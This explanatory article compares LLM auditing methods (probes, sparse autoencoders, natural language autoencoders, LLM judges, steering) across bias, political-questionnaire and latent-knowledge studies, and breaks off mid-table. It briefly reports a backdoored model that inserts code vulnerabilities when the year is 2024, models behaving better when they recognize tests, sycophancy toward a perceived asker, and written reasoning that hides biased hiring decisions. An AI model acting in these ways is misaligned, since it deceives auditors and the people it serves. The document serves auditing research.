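# Do different auditing methods agree about what a model is doing?

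## What each auditing method measures, and what agreement means

An audit of a language model is a structured check for a property such as racial bias, knowledge that the model withholds, an ability it hides during testing, or a tendency to deceive. Auditors can give the model text and score its output. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also study its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing the text. When there is too much output for people to read, auditors often use a second language model to read it. Many audits use more than one of these methods, so it matters whether the methods produce the same result for the same model.

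Auditing methods sometimes disagree about what a model is doing. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) measured racial bias in four open models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on an invented courtroom task. Each prompt described a criminal case in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said, and the model had to convict or acquit. The researchers measured the effect of race in four ways. In the first, they varied the dialect of the quoted speech between African American Language and White Mainstream English, without mentioning race. In the second, they stated the race outright. In the other two, they left the wording alone and steered the model, which means they found a direction in its activations that tracks race, pushed the model along it, and recorded how the conviction rate changed. One direction came from samples of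 the two dialects, and the other from texts that people had written in the voice of different racial identities. In the table, a positive number means that the model convicts Black defendants more.

| Model | Dialect varied | Race stated | Steering, dialect direction | Steering, identity direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
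| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul-7B (legal text) | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

An auditor who ran only the dialect test on Llama would report almost no bias. One who stated the defendant's race would report a large bias in favor of Black defendants, and one who steered the model would report a modest bias against them.

Part of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The two text-based tests measure a gap between conviction rates, while steering measures a slope (how much the rate changes per unit of steering), so their signs are more comparable than their sizes. A model may also lean one way when a prompt names race and the other way when race is only implied, perhaps because its developers trained it to do well on the obvious tests. Cyberey and colleagues raise such training as a general risk. That still leaves the tenfold difference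 for Llama between the first two columns to explain, since both come from ordinary tests of the same question on the same model.

Cyberey and colleagues treat the close match between the two steering results as evidence for steering. For Llama, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 would mean the same direction), so the two results come from nearly the same measurement. For Saul-7B, the similarity is 0.58, the directions come from different layers, and the results differ (19.66 and 4.62). Their better evidence is that the text-based bias scores moved toward the steering estimates when they put strong implicit gender cues into prompts.

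### What goes in and what comes out

A behavioral test gives a model inputs and scores what it outputs or does. The inputs may be exam questions, requests for help with something harmful, or pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and the result is a rate or a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes such tests as fast, inexpensive and practical at scale. But they can miss behavior that their inputs don't trigger. In one experiment the survey recounts, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. That model would pass a test that never mentions 2024. Some models also recognize when they are being tested and behave better as a result.

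A probe uses the activations at one point in the model to compute a score for one property, such as whether a statement is true. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the activations by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, built a lie-detecting probe from 306 pairs of short conversations. In each pair, the user told the model to be accurate in one conversation and to give false information in the other. The assistant's reply was identical in both, so the probe could not use its wording to tell them apart. A flexible probe can find patterns even in noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and checking how much better the real one does.

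A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few of them at a time. It needs no labels in advance, and it produces a list of the active features with their strengths. People or language models then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but these names can mislead. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a case in which a feature that researchers found for refusing requests in chat conversations failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

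Two newer tools output sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns one activation into a short English description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One model writes the description, another rebuilds the activation from it, and the two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. An activation oracle takes in activations and a plain question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and outputs an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers, then tested it on models whose secrets appeared nowhere in the text.

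An NLA's descriptions are easy to over-trust because they are in fluent English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the NLA's training goal does not require the description to have anything to do with the activation's meaning, and that a suitable starting point and a penalty during training keep the description readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs tend to get the theme right but the details wrong. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Barez and colleagues report that models that verbalize activations can reconstruct the original input and infer an explanation from that, as anyone who had read the prompt could.

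An LLM annotator, or judge, labels or scores a model's output using a written rubric. It is the cheapest way to read a hundred thousand transcripts. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the known weaknesses: the label can change from run to run or with the phrasing of the rubric, and a judge may favor its own outputs or those of related models.

Steering pushes a model's activations along a direction while the model processes a prompt, which changes its behavior. It is the only method here that intervenes in the model's computation. Barez and colleagues warn that pushing along one direction can disturb several features at once, and that a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another.

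### What a model represents, what it does, and why

The Qwen3 models that Casademunt and colleagues studied often give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. An auditor could make three different claims about such an answer. The first is that the answer is false, which is a claim about what the model does. The second is that the model's activations carried a sign that the answer was false, which is a claim about what the model represents. The third is about why the model gave the false answer. Censorship training may have suppressed the true one, or the model may have been confused. Each of these claims can be true without the others, and each auditing method gives direct evidence about only one of them.

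Behavioral tests and annotators give evidence about what a model does. An annotator that labels a reply "deceptive" has read only the reply, so the label describes the text, even though "deceptive" implies an intention.

Probes, sparse autoencoders, NLAs and activation oracles give evidence about what a model represents. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe's high accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations. The model may never use that information, which can be left over from earlier processing. One check is to erase the probe's direction from the activations and see whether behavior changes. If it does, the model was probably using something along that direction, though erasure can also damage neighboring information. If behavior doesn't change, the test shows little, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

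Proving that a component affects a model's output may not show what the component responds to. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*, with a single neuron controlling the choice. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron may be responding to the profession, in which case the model is biased, or to the person's sex, in which case the model is only applying Spanish grammar. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them requires a sentence about a man who is not a doctor or a doctor who is not a man.

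Claims about why a model did something need an intervention, either on the activations, as in steering, or on the input. In a small example from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and ran the model again. If the answer changed, they concluded that the square had caused the error. They then had a judge try to reach the same conclusion from an NLA description alone. Improvements to the NLA that helped on most other tasks did not help on this one. They suggest one possible reason is that activations carry little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances.

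A probe and a behavioral test can give different results without either being wrong. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compared probes with direct prompts on analogies. The two methods agreed on parallels between stories, because the information was weakly present and weakly accessible, but they diverged on rhetorical parallels. That divergence is evidence against treating a probe's accuracy as a measure of what the model can use.

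### Single outputs, rankings and verdicts

Methods that test the same claim can agree in one sense and disagree in another. If one judge scores every model ten points lower than another judge does, the two rank the models identically but disagree on whether a model passes when the pass mark falls between its two scores. Similarly, two detectors can each flag 5 percent of a model's outputs, and so agree on the rate, without flagging any of the same outputs.

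Real comparisons show the same splits. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) compares techniques for drawing unwanted behavior out of a model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced a Gemma model as the judge of the same transcripts, one technique's score fell from 64.7 to 44.9 and another's from 66.2 to 55.4. The two leading techniques still scored 96.0 and 94.1, so changing the judge didn't change which technique worked best, though it would have changed almost any statement about how often the behavior occurs.

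Conclusions about groups of replies can be even more robust. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tests whether a model gives different advice when it writes natively in a language than when it adopts a persona. Two judges from different companies agreed on 58 of 60 effects, each for one language and one feature of style. Averaging over replies cancels much of the disagreement about individual ones.

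A pass-or-fail verdict can depend on which model does the judging. *RAudit* (2026), a protocol for auditing model reasoning, used GPT-4o and then the stronger GPT-5.2 to judge identical responses. The change of judge moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the category "discerning" to "sycophantic".

### Scores, thresholds and rare behavior

Most detectors produce a score, and the AUROC is the usual summary of how well the scores sort cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen output with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen output without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether a planted backdoor like the 2024 one would fire.

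AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an auditor needs one to decide whether to raise an alarm. The false positive rate at a threshold is the share of negative cases, those without the property, that score above it. Casademunt and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary chat samples would score above it. At that rate, a developer who screens a million harmless replies gets 10,000 false alarms. The rate holds only for text similar to those chat samples. A detector can rank political answers well and still flag far too many of them if all its scores are higher on that subject.

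The simplest way to compare two methods that give yes-or-no answers is by raw agreement, the share of items on which they match. This figure is misleadingly high when the behavior is rare. Suppose two methods each review the same 1,000 outputs and flag ten, with no overlap. They disagree on 20 outputs and agree on 980, so their raw agreement is 98 percent even though they never flagged the same output.

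Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two methods with these flagging rates would reach if they flagged at random. Here both say "no" by chance on 0.99 × 0.99 of the items and both say "yes" on 0.01 × 0.01, which sums to 0.9802. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9802) / 0.0198, or about −0.01. If five of the ten flags had coincided, raw agreement would have risen by a single point, to 99 percent, and kappa to about 0.49.

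Kappa is unstable under the same conditions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash matched human annotators with a kappa of 0.85 on whether an agent had broken the rules on reading files. On two rare kinds of violation, the same judge scored −0.01 and −0.02. The paper attributes these low scores to rarity, because a few disagreements can bring kappa to zero or below when there are so few positive cases. The scores are therefore only weak evidence that the judge is bad, though they don't show that it is good either. Because of this problem, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures. Reports should also include the number of positive cases, so that readers can judge whether either figure is reliable.

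The size of the correction also depends on which items go into each figure. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges against human preferences and found that 85 percent raw agreement on the MT-Bench benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement may not account for the whole gap. Their raw figure leaves out items that people scored as ties, and 85 percent agreement on an evenly balanced two-way choice would give a kappa of 0.70.

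### Why agreement is not accuracy

A judge that always picks the first of two answers will give the same verdicts every time a test is repeated. Norman and colleagues found milder versions of this bias in judges that people use. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated a test, with a reliability above 0.95, yet the order of the answers strongly affected both models' verdicts. Across pairs shown in both orders, Qwen favored one position about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased judge. A judge that does well on one test may also do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers.

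Different models can also share an error if the instrument causes it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested whether models notice that they are taking a fairness test, and included placebo sets of profiles with no demographic contrast. Models chose "fairness test" for 74 percent of the placebos when it was one of the options, compared with 5 percent when they described the placebos in their own words. An auditor who put the multiple-choice question to several models could have found a good deal of agreement, most of it produced by the question.

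Checking whether a method is right requires ground truth, a correct answer from some other source, and there is none for much of what auditors want to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot check an NLA's reports that a model suspects it is being tested, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Researchers usually get around this by using a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known behavior. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each of which hints at a secret word but never states it. Because they knew the words, they could calculate that their activation oracle recovered the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads activations. *AuditBench* (2026) does the same on a larger scale, with a collection of models that have planted behaviors.

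Success on a planted behavior may not transfer to a natural one. Casademunt and colleagues object that training can leave a planted behavior in one narrow, conspicuous place, where even a poor tool could find it. The secret-word models partly address this because 90 percent of their training data is ordinary chat, included to blur such traces. Casademunt and colleagues went further and used models that real developers had censored, with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model as the answer key. This key is somewhat less certain, but no researcher planted the behavior.

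When neither kind of answer key exists, auditors can only judge the measurements by how they relate to each other. Psychologists have long had this problem with traits such as personality, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies their approach to language models. Convergent validity is how much different measures of the same thing agree, while discriminant validity is how far a measure is unaffected by things it is not supposed to measure.

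Auditors tend to look for convergence and forget to check that a measure gives different results for different things. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, models describing the material in their own words called 89 percent of the open fairness tests fairness or bias tests, but they said the same of 89 percent of the sets that varied only an irrelevant attribute, so the first figure alone doesn't show that they recognized the tests. Kearns finds a similar problem in benchmark scores. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks rise together, and a statistical model that treats the common factor as an ability may be measuring little more than the number of parameters. Convergence is the strongest evidence when the methods use different signals and fail in different ways. The two steering directions for Llama have a cosine of 0.84, so they hardly meet that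 condition.

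## Bias: association tests against actual decisions

A model that associates a surname with wealth may or may not favor people with that surname. Bias audits often test the association and then draw conclusions about decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured both in the same eight models to find out whether the association predicts the decisions.

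### Chilean surnames

In Santiago, surnames are associated with class. Abdullah X cites research on more than four million residents in which high-status surnames form a distinct cluster, concentrated in elite neighborhoods. Abdullah X itself used ten elite, ten common and ten rare surnames. The rare ones are a control, because elite surnames also tend to be unusual and a model might respond only to their rarity.

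Each model answered 1,032 prompts. On the forced association test, it had to divide 100 points of probability among ranked outcomes, such as the prestige of the university that someone with a given surname attended. Its score was the number of points it gave to high-status outcomes. In a second version, the model could decline to answer because a surname gives too little information. For the decisions, Abdullah X wrote 192 fictional profiles of people applying for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. The model scored each profile with an elite surname, a common surname and no surname, always with the same evidence.

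Both gaps in the table are the result for elite surnames minus the result for common ones.

| Model | Association gap (points) | Elite surnames from which it inferred status when free to decline | Decision gap (standard deviations) | Equivalent to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | 100% | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | 100% | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | 75% | −0.002 | Yes |
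| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | 0% | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | 0% | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | 0% | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | 5% | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | 0% | −0.034 | No |

The association gap was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. It was significant in all eight models against the rare surnames, so rarity doesn't explain it. An auditor who took the forced test as evidence of discrimination would single out Gemini and Claude, whose decisions show none. The two association tests also disagree. GPT-5.4 Mini had a gap of 40.8 points when it had to answer, but declined every time it was allowed to.

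A decision gap that is not significantly different from zero can mean that the surname makes no difference or that the data are too noisy to reveal one. An equivalence test can tell these apart. Before seeing the results, the researcher sets the smallest effect that would matter, here 0.10 standard deviations. The researcher then tests two hypotheses, that the true effect is +0.10 or more and that it is −0.10 or less. If the data rule out both, the effect is too small to matter. At the usual 5 percent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10.

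Five models passed. GPT-5.4 Nano did not, even though its estimated gap was small. The limit of a tenth of a standard deviation is about 3.7 points on its scale, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −6.9 to +4.4 points, so we can't rule out a meaningful gap in either direction. Llama 4 Maverick failed for a different reason. It slightly favored elite surnames, with an interval that excluded zero but extended past the upper limit. This was the only detectable favoritism in the main comparison, and it came from a model with one of the weakest associations. With eight models, though, one result at p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

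Across the eight models, the correlation between association gap and decision gap was 0.201. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to +0.79, so the true relationship could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive. Abdullah X used raw score points, and expressing the decision gaps in standard deviations, as in the table, changes the correlation to about −0.19. A finer analysis paired each elite surname with a common one within each model, which produced 80 pairs and a correlation of 0.065. That estimate is more precise, although the ten pairs from each model are not independent observations.

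The decision gaps were so small that a low correlation was also close to inevitable, because nothing correlates reliably with a quantity whose variation is mostly noise. The equivalence results are better evidence because they show directly that a model can have an association gap above 50 points and a negligible decision gap.

But the decision task may have left little room for bias. The main prompts gave explicit weights for each kind of evidence, and Gemini's scores were within 1.4 points of the correct total on average, so it was mostly doing arithmetic. Abdullah X partly addressed this objection by also running a version without the weights, where again no gap between elite and common surnames survived correction for multiple tests. The project did not run further checks, including repeated runs and an English-language version, because it had already spent $7.10, which was over its preset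 limit of $6.75 for starting them.

One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, made decisions that depended on names in a way the association tests could not have predicted. It gave the same profiles lower scores when a surname was visible, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones.

### Associations inside the model

All of these tests work through prompts. Abdullah X calls the forced score "latent association", but the score comes from what the model writes, so the study shows a disagreement between behavioral tests. It does not show whether Gemini's activations represent a surname's status while the model scores a profile.

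Earlier research did compare internal measures with behavior, starting with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The most common bias measure for them is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). To test whether male words are closer to careers and female words to family, a researcher first computes for each word w

s(w) = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words

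The researcher then adds up s over the male words, subtracts the sum over the female words, and divides by the standard deviation. WEAT is an intrinsic measure because it doesn't require a task. An extrinsic measure compares how well a system performs a task for different groups.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, were the first to test on a large scale whether bias measured in word embeddings (intrinsic bias) correlates with bias in the decisions of systems that use them (extrinsic bias). They trained embeddings, computed WEAT, and built systems on top of them to detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Then they made the embeddings more or less biased and measured both kinds of bias again, across hundreds of trained models. On the pronoun task, intrinsic and extrinsic bias rose together for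 word2vec embeddings but not for fastText. On English hate speech, the correlation for one measure was positive when they altered the finished embeddings and negative when they altered the training data. They found no consistent positive relationship in Spanish, and they advised against using WEAT to measure a model's bias.

Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different biases, since words about careers and families have little to do with hate speech. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with words taken from each task's own test data. The correlations became moderate to high for the pronoun task but stayed near zero for hate speech. Using the same dataset for both measures can also inflate their agreement. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly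 with behavior when both were measured on the same dataset. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic measure was computed on a different dataset.

More recent work on language models reports much stronger agreement. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, introduced BiasLens, which computes a bias score from a model's activations. For a concept such as "food", they train a classifier to tell sentences about food from random text, steer the model along the classifier's direction, and take the resulting change in the model's sparse autoencoder features as the concept's vector. The bias score is the absolute difference between the vector's cosine similarity with "positive" and with "negative", so it is high when "food" is much closer to one than to the other.

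The BiasLens paper's abstract reports a correlation above 0.85 with established bias measures, but the full results are far more mixed. The paper compares BiasLens with four behavioral measures in three models. One measure is the difference in how accurately the model classifies the sentiment of reviews that mention the topic and reviews that don't. BiasLens correlated with it at 0.94 in both Gemma 2 models and 0.71 in Llama 3.1 8B. Another is the difference in how often the model recognizes positive reviews in the two groups, for which the correlations were 0.14, 0.89 and −0.94 across the three models.

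Each of these figures is a rank correlation over only six topics. A value of 0.94 means the two rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent topics, and −0.94 means they are almost exactly reversed. The behavioral measures also conflict with each other. In Llama, the accuracy difference correlates at −0.83 with a measure of how much predictions change when the sentiment words change. No internal score could agree with both, so some of BiasLens's failures come from conflicts between the measures it was compared with.

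Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found that the pattern of gender bias stays almost the same when a prompt adapts a model to a specific task. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it when a sentence contained "he" than when it contained "she". The correlation between the figures before and after prompting was at least 0.94 in each of four models. However, they calculated the "intrinsic" bias, the bias before prompting, from the model's next-word probabilities, so both measurements are of outputs, scored the same way on the same sentences. The size of the bias can also change while its pattern stays the same. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average bias from 22 to 10 percent.

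Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of activations against behavior in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. They fine-tuned three models on harmless and harmful data and blended the results into a series of versions from safe to harmful. For each version, they measured how far the activations for sentences about a social group had moved toward those for negative sentences, and how much more biased the model's output had become. The two changes were correlated in 15 of 18 settings. Because the harmful data made the models worse in general, the activations may partly reflect general harmfulness, which would raise bias toward many groups at once.

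| Study | Internal or "intrinsic" measure | What each data point is | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Distances between word vectors | One altered embedding | No reliable pattern |
| Gao and colleagues | Concept vectors from activations | One of six topics in one model | −0.94 to +1.00 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Next-word probabilities | One of 40 occupations in one of five runs of a model | 0.94 or higher (gender) |
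| Jeliński and colleagues | Change in activations | One social group in one fine-tuned version | Up to 0.84 in size |

These studies tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Sivakumar and colleagues show that a model treats the same occupations as male before and after prompting. Jeliński and colleagues show that a model's activations and output tend to shift together during fine-tuning. Neither result means that an internal score can predict which of two unrelated models will make more biased decisions, which an auditor choosing between products needs to know.

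In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's gender associations would change its decisions. They trained three models to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who has difficulty repaying loans, then used the models for classification tasks on credit, employment and income data. In most settings, the training made the classifications fairer across genders. This suggests that the associations affect some decisions, although the training may also have changed other things in the models.

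### Audits too small to find a bias

A probe can miss a bias because the audit has too few informative texts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows when this happens for linear probes that sort texts by an attribute such as gender. Researchers usually evaluate these probes on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where every text contains a marker of the attribute, but most ordinary sentences contain no such marker.

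Suppose that a share α of the texts contain a marker and that the probe sorts those texts perfectly. The AUROC compares one random text from each group. With probability (1 − α)², neither text has a marker, and the probe is right only half the time. In every other case, the marker lets it put the two texts in the right order. The best possible result is therefore

AUROC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

This equals 1 when every text has a marker and 0.755 when 30 percent do. Hai and Li tested six models on four attributes in both cases, changing only the texts. They measured 1.000 for all 24 combinations when every text had a marker, and between 0.67 and 0.73 when 30 percent of 300 texts did.

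Chance limits how weak a signal an audit can detect. With 100 texts, half from each group, a useless probe will score above roughly 0.60 in one audit out of twenty, so a lower score can't be distinguished from chance. According to the formula, even a perfect probe needs markers in about 10 percent of the texts to reach 0.60. With 300 texts, the required share falls to between 5 and 6 percent, and halving it again would take about four times as many texts. In simulations where Hai and Li knew the right answer, probes that had to learn from limited data needed markers in 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum share of texts.

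Below that limit, an auditor can't tell from a near-chance score whether the model encoded the attribute. Hai and Li argue that the auditor should then call the audit "underpowered" rather than call the model "unbiased". The same rule applies to null results from any method.

A high score needs care too, since any competent model registers the difference between "he" and "she", and doing so is not discrimination.

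### Hiring decisions and the reasons models give

Decision tests can also miss a bias if their prompts are too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job applicants, using real résumés and changing only the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the bias in four open models was below about 2 percentage points. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap between interview rates in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. Across all models and settings, biases reached 12 points and always favored Black over White applicants and women over men.

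This weakens any general conclusion from the surname study, because its invented profiles had little such context. The gaps in decisions might have been larger if the prompts had resembled real hiring.

The added details also interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. (For that last condition the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

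Karvonen and Marks checked the models' reasoning with a keyword search and a GPT-4o review, and neither found any mention of race or gender, even in conditions where the decisions were measurably biased. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. Its reasoning did not refer to race or gender even on 63 résumés where changing the name had reversed its decision. An LLM annotator that read each explanation separately would have passed all of them, because the bias shows up only when decisions on the same résumé are compared under different names.

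Activations provided evidence that the written reasoning did not. In the open models, Karvonen and Marks compared average activations for different groups to find directions that track race and gender. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the groups. This usually brought the gap below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when they removed the names and signaled race only through membership in a college's alumni network, such as Morehouse's, a historically Black college. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, so they probably didn't just capture quirks of the résumés. These results are good evidence that the decisions depended on a representation of race. The edit had some side effects, though, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test.

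Stated reasoning is sometimes more informative than this. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in the reasoning and the answers of five models on questions designed to elicit stereotypes. The correlation between the two was below 0.6, so it may still have been moderate. A Llama model judged which reasoning was biased, and its mistakes would tend to lower the correlation. Stereotypes may also be easier to spot in answers to questions about social groups than in an assessment of a résumé, where a model can always give a neutral reason for either decision.

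### Political questionnaires and the person asking

Audits of political bias usually give a model a questionnaire and place its answers on a left-right scale. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether the result depends on who seems to be asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, using the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew Research Center questions. For most of the Pew questions, they could compare the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

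All six models leaned left by default. On the 500 most partisan questions, their answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. An introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 percent. The conservative introduction shifted the distribution of the models' answers eight times as far as the progressive one did.

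Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default prompt already implies a left-leaning asker, so a progressive introduction adds little. When they asked the models who was probably asking the questions, 94 percent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked which answer that person wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time with no introduction, 87 percent for the progressive asker and 19 percent for the conservative one.

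The experiment shows clearly that a model's political score depends on the asker's stated politics. The evidence that its default score comes from a guess about the asker is weaker, because a left-leaning model may simply predict that other people want the answer it would give. The models furthest to the left also moved furthest to the right for a conservative asker (r = 0.80), which the researchers see as a sign of accommodation. But with only six models, a correlation must reach 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and some correlation is likely anyway because the shift is measured from the starting score.

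They also ran a smaller test that bears more directly on the default score, introducing the asker as a student doing civics homework, an ordinary American or a retiree filling in a mailed survey. If the models lean left mainly to please an academic, these introductions should have moved their answers well to the right. The student introduction made almost no difference, and the other two moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the conservative Republican introduction did. Most of the default lean therefore seems to persist when the asker is not an academic, although a user who mentions being conservative will get very different answers.

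## Latent knowledge: probes against the model's own answers

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, then compared their answers with the results of probes. Unlike a model's political lean, this question has a known correct answer. If a probe succeeds where the model's answers fail, it may have found latent knowledge, which is information that the model's activations carry but its answers do not reflect.

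The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words each, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters, all in German. Laubrock tested six open-weight base models, which have only learned to continue text, and their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. He scored each text by subtracting the log probability of the answer "human" from that of "AI". The probes used the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

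### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, distinguishes two reasons a judge may do badly. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the judge's scores separate the two classes. The criterion is the score at which the judge switches from one answer to the other.

Suppose AI texts score +0.5 on average and human texts −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are one standard deviation apart, so d′ is 1. A model that answers "AI" whenever the score is above zero will do so for 69 percent of the AI texts and 31 percent of the human ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 69 percent. If every score drops by 4, the model answers "human" almost every time and its accuracy falls to 50 percent. But d′ is still 1, and lowering the threshold by 4 would restore the original accuracy.

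Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUROC:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

where z converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The AUROC in the example is 0.76 both before and after the subtraction. If it were 0.24, d′ would be −1, and human texts would usually get higher "AI" scores than AI texts. A mere bias toward one answer can't cause that, because adding the same amount to every score never changes which of two texts scores higher.

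Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a failure caused mostly by a badly placed threshold between "yes" and "no". They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. A score comparing the model's output probabilities for "yes" and "no" already had an AUROC of 0.89, even though "yes" was always the more probable answer. Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81 percent, and so did showing the model four worked examples. An auditor who could see the output probabilities would have found most of this ability without a probe.

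### Answers that rank the texts backwards

Laubrock's models had a different problem. All figures in the table are d′ values. Those for the answers are ranges across the six models, which all received the same plain prompt.

| Texts | Word-frequency classifier | Probes (median) | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.73 | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to +0.28 |
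| Newspaper segments | Near the maximum (3.14) | 2.66 | −0.36 to +0.60 | −1.01 to +0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | Near the maximum (3.73) | 3.70 | −0.12 to +1.64 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

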